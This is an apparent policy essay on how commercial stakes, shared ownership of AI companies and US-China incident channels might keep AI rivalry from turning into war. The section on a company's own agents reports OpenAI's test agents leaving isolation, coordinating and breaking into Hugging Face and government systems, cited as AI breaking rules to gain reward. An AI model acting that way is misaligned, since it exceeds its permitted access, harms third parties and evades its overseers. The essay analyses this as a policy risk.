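In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps first by secretly interfering with model training and, if that failed, by attacking data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

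In Powell's terms, sabotage would reduce the expected shift in power with less damage than a war. A state that could rely on sabotage would have less reason to invade or bomb another state.

But a government would first have to know when a rival's project had become dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. A state might sabotage an ordinary commercial model by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late.

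The threat of retaliation may not keep sabotage within limits either. Mueller argues that a state is hard to deter if it expects its attack to remain secret. A state losing the race might even accept retaliation in kind because its rival would lose more, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to focus on avoiding a strategic disaster, whoever is ahead and however fast AI advances.

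Sabotage would mostly damage private property, so Amazon and its investors would have good reason to oppose any AI project that China was likely to attack. They could also protect their data centres better, as companies in the Gulf are doing. That would make sabotage harder and leave a frightened rival to choose between doing nothing and using more force.

### Lobbying time and crisis time

Companies and investors have usually needed weeks or months to change a policy. The table compares the speed of some of their actions with the speed of past crises.

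| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's lawsuit, from the federal ban to the main California ruling | 6 months |
| Nvidia's lobbying to resume sales of the H20 chip | About 3 months |
| Microsoft's withdrawal of services from Unit 8200, after the first newspaper report | About 7 weeks |
| Trump's retreat on tariffs in April 2025, after markets fell | 1 week |
| Cuban missile crisis, from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's retreat | 13 days |
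| July 1914, from Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Germany's declaration of war on Russia | 9 days |
| Iran war, from the first strikes to the drone attack on Amazon's data centres | About 1 day |

A court can issue an emergency order more quickly, and Anthropic got its first one in about a month. A board can act within days, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 when it dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. An investor can sell shares in seconds, but an organised divestment campaign takes far longer. In the 1970s, American campaigners were already pressing universities to sell shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, but Congress did not impose broad sanctions until 1986.

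Falling markets are probably the only commercial pressure that could affect a crisis lasting a week or two, but stock exchanges close overnight and at weekends. The Iran war began on a Saturday, and the first drones hit Amazon's data centres before American exchanges reopened.

Even diplomats, whose job is to manage crises, can be too slow. Fearon describes how Germany's ambassador in London began reporting on 26 July 1914 that Britain might join France and Russia, but the German chancellor suspected a bluff. The British foreign secretary may not have understood until 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning, and by then Germany and Austria-Hungary would have found it harder to back down.

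AI could leave even less time. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders will have to decide under pressure while receiving huge amounts of AI-generated information. A sudden cyberattack might also give the side that struck first an advantage.

Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each gain by shooting the other in the back. Suppose state A would win a war with probability 0.6 if it attacked first and 0.4 if its rival did. If each side would lose 0.05 from the fighting itself, no settlement can remove both sides' temptation to attack, because the advantage of going first, 0.2, is greater than their combined losses of 0.1. If each leader also counts a commercial loss of 0.1, the combined losses rise to 0.3 and a stable settlement becomes possible.

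The leaders would have to care about that loss before the crisis began, since nobody would have time to persuade them during it. Companies therefore have the most influence between crises, when governments make their war plans and estimate the losses a conflict would bring. Companies can also set limits on their services in advance. Starlink was already inactive near Crimea when Ukraine's drones approached Sevastopol, so Musk only had to refuse a request to turn it on.

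Cyberattacks could also make leaders more hesitant. In his chapter on AGI, Fearon suggests that commanders who suspect an enemy has hacked their systems will be less confident that a complicated operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, both may be slower to attack. But a leader who believes that only the other side's systems are compromised may become bolder.

### When a company's own agents cause the crisis

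AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of how well they could hack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get the rewards they are trained to seek.

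The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI couldn't have given the US government a reliable answer about who had done it.

Agents being tested or trained have reached government systems too, including, in 2026, the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI made this public only in late September, although officials may have heard about it earlier. It had paused training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure.

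Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. A Chinese ministry hit by the same intrusion would probably have been more suspicious. Its investigators might have traced the intrusion to American computers running a model from a company with a Pentagon contract. Washington would have denied responsibility in good faith, without knowing what had happened. If OpenAI had admitted a week later that its agents were to blame, Beijing would have had reason to doubt the next American denial.

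In a calm period, China would probably have protested and perhaps punished the company. Both countries already put up with a great deal of espionage. During a confrontation over Taiwan, however, an intrusion into a port or a military network could look like preparation for an attack. A Chinese commander might have had only hours to respond, whereas OpenAI had taken a week to identify its own agents.

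OpenAI would have had the records that could show the intrusion was an accident, so it could have helped to calm the crisis. But a company in this position has reasons to wait. Its lawyers will want to know what happened before it admits anything, and its share price may fall when it does. If it waits, the United States and China can't pass on its warning through the channel for AI incidents that they announced in September 2026.

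Competition makes such accidents more likely. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads companies to neglect safety and security. He thinks private decisions about developing and releasing models now change the competitive balance within weeks or months. A company that spends an extra month isolating its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't.

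### More to lose

Fast adoption of AI also gives more people a reason to want peace. A bank that uses AI only to answer customers' questions could manage without it during a war, but once the bank relies on AI for most of its programming, its shareholders, staff and customers would all suffer if new chips stopped arriving. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers are also harder for a politician to dismiss than a few technology companies.

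The stake might even grow fast enough to offset the danger from faster shifts in power. Under Powell's simplified condition, a declining state holds back if war would destroy more than Δ/(1 + Δ) of the benefits, where Δ is the expected shift in power. If faster progress doubled that shift from 20 to 40 percentage points, the losses needed to prevent an attack would grow by only about 70 per cent, from about 17 to 29 per cent of the benefits.

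Adoption could plausibly increase the losses by that much, but leaders would also have to take the new losses into account. A rumour about one laboratory's breakthrough can change a government's expectations within days, whereas banks and hospitals may take years to organise a lobby. If American businesses use only American models and Chinese businesses use only Chinese ones, each government may also think that its economy could survive a break with the other.

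Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives another reason to welcome speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states cannot tell how close their rivals are and may misjudge them. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. But companies and governments in close competition have reasons to keep their progress secret. Her argument is strongest if the United States and China reach AGI at about the same time, because neither would then have to fear a large shift in power.

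## Cross-border ownership of AI companies as a safeguard

Once a crisis begins, companies have little time to change a government's mind, so a commercial stake works better if the country's leader already cares about it. One way to create such a stake is to let a rival government own part of the leading AI companies, so that a war would cost that government money.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this idea most fully. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies should develop AGI under government rules, and that investors from every country, including rival states, should be able to buy shares in them.

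### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's main example is a single American corporation listed on a stock exchange, where individuals, charities, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds from around the world could buy its shares. The limit on ownership by investors from any one foreign country would be high, such as 20 per cent. The US government would still set safety rules and could stop the company from selling a product or developing a more advanced model.

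Every share would earn the same profit, but some classes would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but the company might sell the other classes only to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. Suppose class A makes up 80 per cent of the shares, class B 19 per cent and class C 1 per cent. A country that owned 15 per cent of the company, all in class A, would receive 15 per cent of the profits but only 1.2 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely too, but the classes let a host government accept a rival's money without giving the rival much control.

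A government might be tempted to expropriate an AGI company, seizing it or most of its value, because the company might earn enormous profits and be vital to national security. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading their factories across important political districts, but an AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for putting others out of work. Bostrom therefore wants the host government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could also keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad.

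His most unusual safeguard is a shared off switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by withholding their messages, but five could not.

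Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies, which is closer to today's industry. He doesn't choose between the two versions, and he intends either one for the period before superintelligence. After that, he thinks governments may need quite different arrangements.

### The argument for peace

Bostrom's case that shared ownership would reduce conflict depends on four premises.

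1. The host country lets rivals buy enough shares to matter.
2. Rivals trust that they will keep the shares and the income from them.
3. A share of the profits and some influence make rivals resent the leader less, so they race less and have less reason to attack or sabotage it.
4. Influential owners in many countries, including the host, defend the company's property rights because their own wealth depends on them.

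State ownership would also make lobbying unnecessary, because a sovereign wealth fund's losses already belong to its government. If the Chinese state stood to lose $300 billion in a war over Taiwan, Xi Jinping would know that without hearing it from Alibaba, though he might still think Taiwan was worth more.

### Would Washington let China buy in?

American policy currently leaves only a narrow opening for Chinese investors. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump told officials to restrict Chinese-linked investment in American technology, but he welcomed passive investment from all foreigners, meaning stakes without votes, board seats or access to private technical information. A small holding of non-voting shares might therefore be acceptable, but Bostrom recognises that investors from countries on poor terms with the United States may need special waivers.

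In 2023 the US government made a Saudi fund sell its shares in a small AI chip company, even though Saudi Arabia is an American partner. A Chinese state fund with 15 per cent of OpenAI would face much stronger opposition. Members of Congress would probably object even if the shares carried no votes, since a large shareholder can influence managers who want its money.

Beijing might not want to buy shares, either. If the company issued new ones, China's money would help pay for American data centres that the Chinese military regards as a threat. Buying from existing shareholders would avoid this, but would still put a great deal of Chinese wealth in a country that could freeze it.

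### The frozen Russian reserves

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Most of the money was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. Russia still legally owned the reserves, but from 2024 the EU used most of the profits Euroclear earned on them to help Ukraine.

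In 2025 European governments considered using the reserves themselves to back a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium objected, partly because it feared lawsuits and damage to Euroclear's reputation, and in December the EU decided to borrow the money instead. Respect for property protected Russia's legal title for almost four years, but not its access to the money, which is what a government needs in a crisis.

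American law makes a similar distinction. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue under it. But the president can freeze foreign assets in a declared emergency, and courts have generally not treated a freeze as a taking. If a foreign country attacks the United States, the president can confiscate that country's property.

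The reserves also failed to prevent the invasion. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that nobody could have predicted the freeze. If he was being honest, the reserves failed as a deterrent because Moscow didn't think they were at risk. Chinese leaders can't make that mistake now, so a stake in an American company might deter them more, but the risk of a freeze also gives them a better reason not to buy one.

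A freeze can still be useful after a conflict has started, because it gives the owner an incentive to negotiate to get its money back. The United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and their release was part of the agreement that freed the hostages in 1981. Confiscating the assets would have removed that incentive.

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a LessWrong review of the proposal, reports the objection that even the US government may be unable to make credible promises to foreign shareholders. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely to happen, rather than less desirable. He adds that strong demand for US government bonds shows investors still expect Washington to honour its financial commitments. But bond buyers as a group are a poor guide to what Beijing expects. China's reported holdings of these bonds fell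 by nearly half between 2013 and 2025, though it may also hold some through other countries.

### What a 15 per cent stake is worth in a crisis

Suppose an American AI company is worth $2 trillion and a rival state owns 15 per cent of it, a stake worth $300 billion. In a crisis, the United States would seize the stake with probability q even if the rival held back, and with certainty if the rival attacked.

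The rival can therefore expect to keep (1 − q) × $300 billion by holding back and nothing by attacking. The difference is the stake's deterrent value:

D = (1 − q) × s × V,

where s is the share the rival owns and V is the value of the company. Suppose also that, without the stake, attacking would be worth $200 billion more to the rival's leader than holding back. The table shows how the result changes as relations get worse.

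| State of relations | Probability of seizure without an attack (q) | Deterrent value | Does the stake prevent an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 0.05 | $285 billion | Yes |
| New sanctions and threats | 0.30 | $210 billion | Barely |
| Naval confrontation | 0.60 | $120 billion | No |
| Host preparing for war | 0.90 | $30 billion | No |

The stake no longer prevents an attack once q exceeds one in three. Its deterrent value is highest when no one is considering an attack and falls towards zero as war approaches, because a rival that expects to lose its shares anyway has no reason to avoid attacking in order to keep them.

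The stake might disappear even sooner. If the rival could sell its shares quickly for 80 per cent of their value, it would do better to sell as soon as q passed 0.2. A large sale would at least alert other governments that something was wrong, but they might find it hard to interpret. Russia cut the dollar's share of its reserves to about 16 per cent by mid-2021, which looked as much like a precaution against sanctions as preparation for an invasion.

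More protection for shareholders doesn't always make peace more likely. If the shares were safe from seizure even after an attack, the rival would lose only the value they lost because of the war. A war that destroyed 60 per cent of the company's value would cost the rival $180 billion, less than the $200 billion it hoped to gain. The best rule for deterrence is to guarantee the shares while the owner keeps the peace and take them if it attacks. It would be hard to agree on what counts as an attack, because Washington might want to include a cyberattack or customs duties on Taiwan's trade, while Beijing would not.

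China would have more reason to trust the arrangement if American investors owned a similar share of Chinese companies, since each government could then retaliate against a seizure. Bostrom says any technologically capable country could host such a company. But China's restrictions on foreign investors and its control over its own companies would make American shareholders nervous, and US rules already bar many such investments.

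### Do profits make up for military weakness?

Shares in an AGI company would give a rival state money but not the company's technology. Bostrom accepts that the host country may restrict sales of the most capable AI because of its military uses. He also accepts that China might pursue its own project even if it had invested heavily in American companies and trusted Washington to respect its shares.

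He claims only that ownership might reduce the urgency or scale of China's efforts. Ownership might do more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could kill everyone, since a country that stopped would still share in the other country's success. This is reasonable, but a danger that clear would give China a strong reason to stop even without shares.

The host would also gain more than the rival. Suppose the company earned $1 trillion a year in profit. At the present federal rate of 21 per cent, the United States would collect $210 billion in tax. If China owned 15 per cent of the company, it would be entitled to at most $118.5 billion of the remaining profit. The shares would make China richer, but it could still fall further behind the United States. Bostrom notes that some people's wishes are positional, meaning they care about their rank as well as what they have. Governments worried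 about their security have particularly good reason to care about rank.

In the earlier example using Powell's model of preventive war, where neither leader counted commercial losses, the declining state expected 0.40 of the benefits each year from attacking and 0.28 from waiting. A guaranteed payment of more than 0.12 a year from the rising state would make waiting the better choice. But that would leave the rising state with less than 0.60, and it could get 0.72 by fighting once it was stronger, so it would have a reason to cancel the payment. A share certificate is another promise from the rising state, so it can't solve the commitment problem unless something else makes the promise credible.

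The single-company version could make this problem worse. In Bostrom's example, governments help the chosen company gain a big lead, partly by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. A rival state might accept this if it trusted its shares, but otherwise it would have more reason to launch a preventive attack. Several companies with similar models would be safer in this respect.

Bostrom also argues that shared ownership is fairer than nationalisation, which might reduce resentment. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He roughly estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be about 0.96 for a nationalised project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. The comparison is useful for judging fairness between people, but Chinese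 leaders will probably care more about how much China owns than about how evenly ownership is spread among individuals.

### Who would defend a foreign shareholder?

Bostrom compares wide ownership to a common practice among mining and infrastructure companies, which invite prominent local families to invest so that the government will hesitate to seize a project. Rich and powerful Americans with shares in an AGI company would similarly oppose its nationalisation.

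A company's other owners have much less reason to oppose a seizure that affects only Chinese shareholders. If the government cancelled a 15 per cent stake and the company kept its value, every remaining share would be worth about 18 per cent more. The other owners might worry about being next, or about foreign investors demanding higher returns, but they would also have made a large profit.

The votes may also belong to cautious institutions. Bostrom cites a finding that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Such firms have to comply with sanctions. Western fund managers lost billions of dollars on Russian securities in 2022 without stopping their governments from sanctioning Russia.

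Governments can also increase their control over AI companies without seizing them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with subsidies, export controls, government contracts and small equity stakes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. Kalash suggests that a public fund should hold any such stake without directing the business, and warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may regulate it less strictly. A Chinese shareholder would instead worry that the government, as a part-owner, also had the power to freeze its shares.

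### Data centres abroad and shutdown keys

Spreading data centres across countries would leave the US government with less to seize. If it broke its promises, the other governments could take over the centres on their territory. Bostrom regards this option as a last resort that gives those governments some protection.

A seized data centre would soon lose much of its value without new chips, the latest models and the company's engineers. Moving models abroad gives spies more places to steal them from and exposes the company to expropriation by several governments instead of one. In wartime, foreign data centres can become targets, as Amazon's did in the Gulf.

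Shared ownership might protect data centres a little. Iran had no stake in the buildings it attacked, whereas a state that owned 15 per cent of an AI company would bear $1.5 billion of the loss if it destroyed one of the company's $10 billion data centres. That amount would be trivial to a government already willing to fight a major war.

Shutdown keys held by other countries would in theory protect shareholders better, because those countries could respond to a seizure within hours. But they could also stop software that the American military might be using. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain partly because it feared that Claude might refuse a task, and it would probably object much more strongly to an off switch in foreign hands. If the military used separate data centres without the switch, the keys would protect investors' profits but do little to reassure a rival that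 feared an attack. The host country would also control the buildings and might eventually find a way around the switch.

### Bostrom's defence of an imperfect model

Bostrom's general reply to such objections is that we should compare his model with realistic alternatives. A secret US project would exclude the roughly 96 per cent of the world's population who live outside the United States, and would give rivals a stronger reason to race. Shared ownership uses existing laws and institutions, needs no large government budget and appeals to the companies now building AI.

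This is a good argument against nationalisation. Algon's comparison table also lists shared ownership as reducing international conflict and a national project as increasing it, although many of its entries are the reviewer's own judgements. The case for moving beyond today's arrangements is weaker, because foreign investors can already buy shares in Alphabet and Anthropic, and the investors the model would most easily add come from friendly countries.

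Algon also reports a criticism from the computer scientist Wei Dai that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for making human extinction more likely. Bostrom replies that it would be wrong to punish people financially for following the rules of the time, and that governments could still raise taxes on very large gains. Wide ownership could also create a problem for peace, because every new shareholder profits if the company succeeds quickly and so might oppose a slowdown.

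### A joint US-China laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that the United States and China should share the technology itself. They argue that neither government would give up advanced AI, because its civilian benefits are too large. But copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could end the race by giving its rival a copy.

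Either country could still hide its best model and share a worse one, so Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The merged laboratory would get enough money, chips and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. It would produce one base model, which each country would adapt to its own values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country with too few chips.

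This would do far more than shares to avert a preventive war, because neither side would expect the other to become much stronger. Washington also couldn't freeze a model and chips that were already in China. But each government would still have to believe that its rival had no better secret project, perhaps one using ideas from the joint laboratory. The United States would also have to supply China with huge numbers of the chips it now restricts, and give up its lead.

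*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable, largely because of espionage. That objection is weaker if both countries are meant to receive the same model, but American officials would still worry about China learning how to build the next one alone.

### An allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. It models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners paid different amounts and received different levels of access. The United States would make the final decisions, but allies could object or withdraw. The paper ranks this arrangement as more peaceful but less feasible than either private or national projects.

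The main argument that a multinational AI project would be peaceful is that a project with many members can't easily hide an attack. The United States would have to persuade allies and companies before using advanced AI against China. The partners would also need to tell each other when they planned large training runs, and could pass some of that information to Beijing.

However, China would remain outside the partnership, which would continue to restrict China's access to chips. The paper presents a clear lead over China as an advantage because it would let the partners spend more time on safety. But Beijing could see the same lead as justification for a preventive attack. Better information would help only if it showed that the partnership was less dangerous than China feared.

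The F-35 programme also shows that even an ally can lose its stake. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey had already paid about $1.4 billion towards the programme, and the aircraft built for it stayed in the United States.

### An Intelsat for AI

Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global network of communications satellites, starting in the 1960s. Member countries owned shares and voted largely according to how much they invested in and used the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent for governing AGI than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

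In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill has since described the version he prefers. A small group of democracies would found the project, with the United States holding 52 per cent. He writes that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He isn't confident about every detail.

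Other governments might see an official partnership as more legitimate than shares in an American corporation, and they might lose less of the profits to US taxes. But Intelsat didn't unite Cold War rivals at first. The Soviet Union built a competing system, Intersputnik, and China joined Intelsat only in 1977, after its relations with Washington had improved. An outsider such as China would find a monopoly on AGI harder to accept than a satellite network, because it couldn't safely wait years to join.

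Written agreements between governments can also fail when a technology becomes important enough. In 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that the United States and Britain would continue their nuclear cooperation after the war, but Congress ended most of it in 1946.

### Sharing benefits without ownership

A government could also give other countries money, medicines or cheap access to AI without selling them any part of a company. One argument for this is fairness, since people everywhere bear some of the risk from AI. Another is that poorer countries may have something to trade, because developers train models on data from people around the world. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares this to the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide genetic resources receive a share of the benefits from using them. It is unclear, though,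 how much bargaining power the data gives poorer countries.

Benefit-sharing could begin quickly and would include people too poor to buy shares. But most of the countries where those people live were never likely to fight the United States. The benefits China would value most, chips and powerful models, are also the ones with military uses.

Benefits that a country has already received can't restrain it much, because it keeps them whatever it does. Only the prospect of future benefits gives it a reason to hold back, and the donor can withhold those without seizing anything. Copeland makes the same point about trade.

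The table compares the five proposals from China's point of view. Its entries are judgements.

| Proposal | What China would receive | Could Washington take it back? | Effect on the military gap | Prospect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Profits and perhaps a few votes | Yes, by freezing the shares | Almost none | Poor for large stakes |
| Joint US-China laboratory | The same models and similar computing power | Only future deliveries | Closes most of it | Very poor |
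| Allied partnership | Some information about training runs | It could stop sharing | Probably widens it | Fair among allies |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Possible membership later | Depends on the treaty | Widens it until China joins | Poor |
| Benefit-sharing | Money or limited access to AI | Yes, by ending future payments or access | Small if the benefits are civilian | Fair for civilian benefits |

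The proposals that would reassure China most are also the hardest for Washington to accept. Washington risks little by selling China shares in AI companies because it can freeze them later, but that also gives Beijing little reason to rely on them. A shared model would be worth more to China because the United States couldn't take it back.

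## Rules and agreements that would let commercial restraint work

Foreign ownership of AI companies would give a rival government something to lose in a conflict, but it would not solve two other problems. Companies that want peace may still lack influence, and a government that listens to them may fear its rival more than it fears the losses. Governments, companies and insurers have begun to build arrangements that could help with these two problems, mostly for reasons other than keeping the peace.

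### The US-China channel for AI incidents

A warning that arrives before either side retaliates gives everyone, including companies, more time to respond. The United States and China raised the idea of an emergency line between their capitals in 2023, at their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, held near San Francisco.

At the next meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the new Trump administration showed little interest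 in going further. The talks revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

In September Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to begin a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

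If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese port's network, the company would tell the US government, which would send Beijing the times of the intrusion and the addresses of the computers involved. Chinese investigators could compare these with their own records. A match wouldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, but a government that had planned an attack would be unlikely to share information that China could use to stop it.

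Reporting rules inside the United States are too slow for a crisis between states. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The 15-day limit is longer than the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days. A better rule would require a company to first notify the federal government within hours of learning that its agents had entered a foreign system, and would let it correct the details later without penalty. Companies would also have to watch their agents more closely, since OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

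The two governments haven't publicly defined an incident or named the people who would answer the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly hear about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

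The channel could also fail because one side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be talking regularly before a crisis. China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue within the trade negotiations, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, so a dispute over chips could interrupt it. But the two men already deal with companies' complaints, and they can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs.

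Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's account that the two agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides followed the rule, it might not slow a crisis much, because a tired commander can approve a machine's recommendation in seconds.

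The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. No result had been widely reported by early December. Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results are already close to the most the relationship allows.

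Another promise from September could matter more to companies that ship through the Taiwan Strait. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders opposed tolls on international waterways. China denies that the strait contains international waters, and a customs duty on goods isn't quite a toll on ships, so Beijing could still tax trade bound for Taiwan. A written rule that covered this case would give chip companies something definite to defend, whereas at present they can only ask both governments to stay calm.

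### Promises from the leading country

Better communication doesn't help if a government correctly understands its rival's plans and fears them. *Demonstrating Restraint* asks how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The paper accepts that this would be very hard if those countries were sure that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI and use it against them. But they probably aren't sure, so modest reassurance might be enough.

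Suppose, to use invented figures, that Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall danger of destruction is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If Beijing considers that outcome ten times as bad as a preventive war, and thinks a war would prevent it, it attacks when the danger exceeds 10 per cent. Reassurance that lowered the last probability from 50 to 35 per cent would reduce the overall danger to about 9 per cent, just below the threshold.

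Commercial losses would raise the level of danger at which China would fight. If trade and investment made the war twice as bad for Beijing, the feared outcome would be only five times as bad as fighting, and China would hold back until the chance of that outcome passed 20 per cent. The same commercial stake prevents more wars when each side is less afraid, so companies with a stake in peace have a reason to support reassurance.

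The simplest measure is a public promise not to use AI against other countries' sovereignty. Political scientists call this tying hands, because breaking the promise would damage a leader's reputation at home and abroad. The paper also lists rules about who may use powerful AI inside the government, limits under war powers law, and hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. It classes escrow arrangements and some other mechanisms as speculative, partly because they depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

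According to the paper, an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed everything the government hoped to gain. Commercial penalties are particularly weak deterrents. If the United States put $300 billion of its companies' foreign assets at risk, that would be about 1 per cent of its annual output today, but only 0.1 per cent if AI made its economy ten times larger.

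A rival may also trust one president's intentions but not the next one's, or expect the same president to want more once he has more power. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China if they thought they had gained from the breach.

Some Americans will object that any reassurance is a concession to an adversary. The paper argues in reply that preventive war would do great harm to the United States even if it won, and that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. This reply is good if the risk of preventive war is substantial. If the risk is as low as Burdette and Demelash found, the United States should give up much less for reassurance, though a public promise would still be worth making because it sacrifices so little.

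AI companies would have to carry out one of the measures themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests writing respect for sovereignty into the documents, often called model specifications, that describe how developers train a model to behave. A company could publish the passage, and outside testers could check whether the model refused to help overthrow a foreign government. But the military could train a separate version without the rule. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic also accepted that a model's trained refusals can be a supply risk, so a company that adopted the rule to reassure the Chinese government might lose business with the US government.

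A company can't reassure China just by being private, either. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

### Agreements between rival companies

AI companies would have more influence if several acted together, because the Pentagon could not replace them all as it replaced Anthropic. But the main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

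Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that a coordinated pause may be both the most useful agreement and the one with the most legal risk. Companies would tell each other when a model failed a safety test, stop developing models of that kind, and resume once they had adequate protections. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act. Sharing reports of incidents or near misses is legally safer, though competitors still have to be careful about commercially sensitive details.

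OpenAI's charter contains a smaller version of the problem. The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and help it. Felstead thinks the decision to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own, but helping would require an agreement with a competitor.

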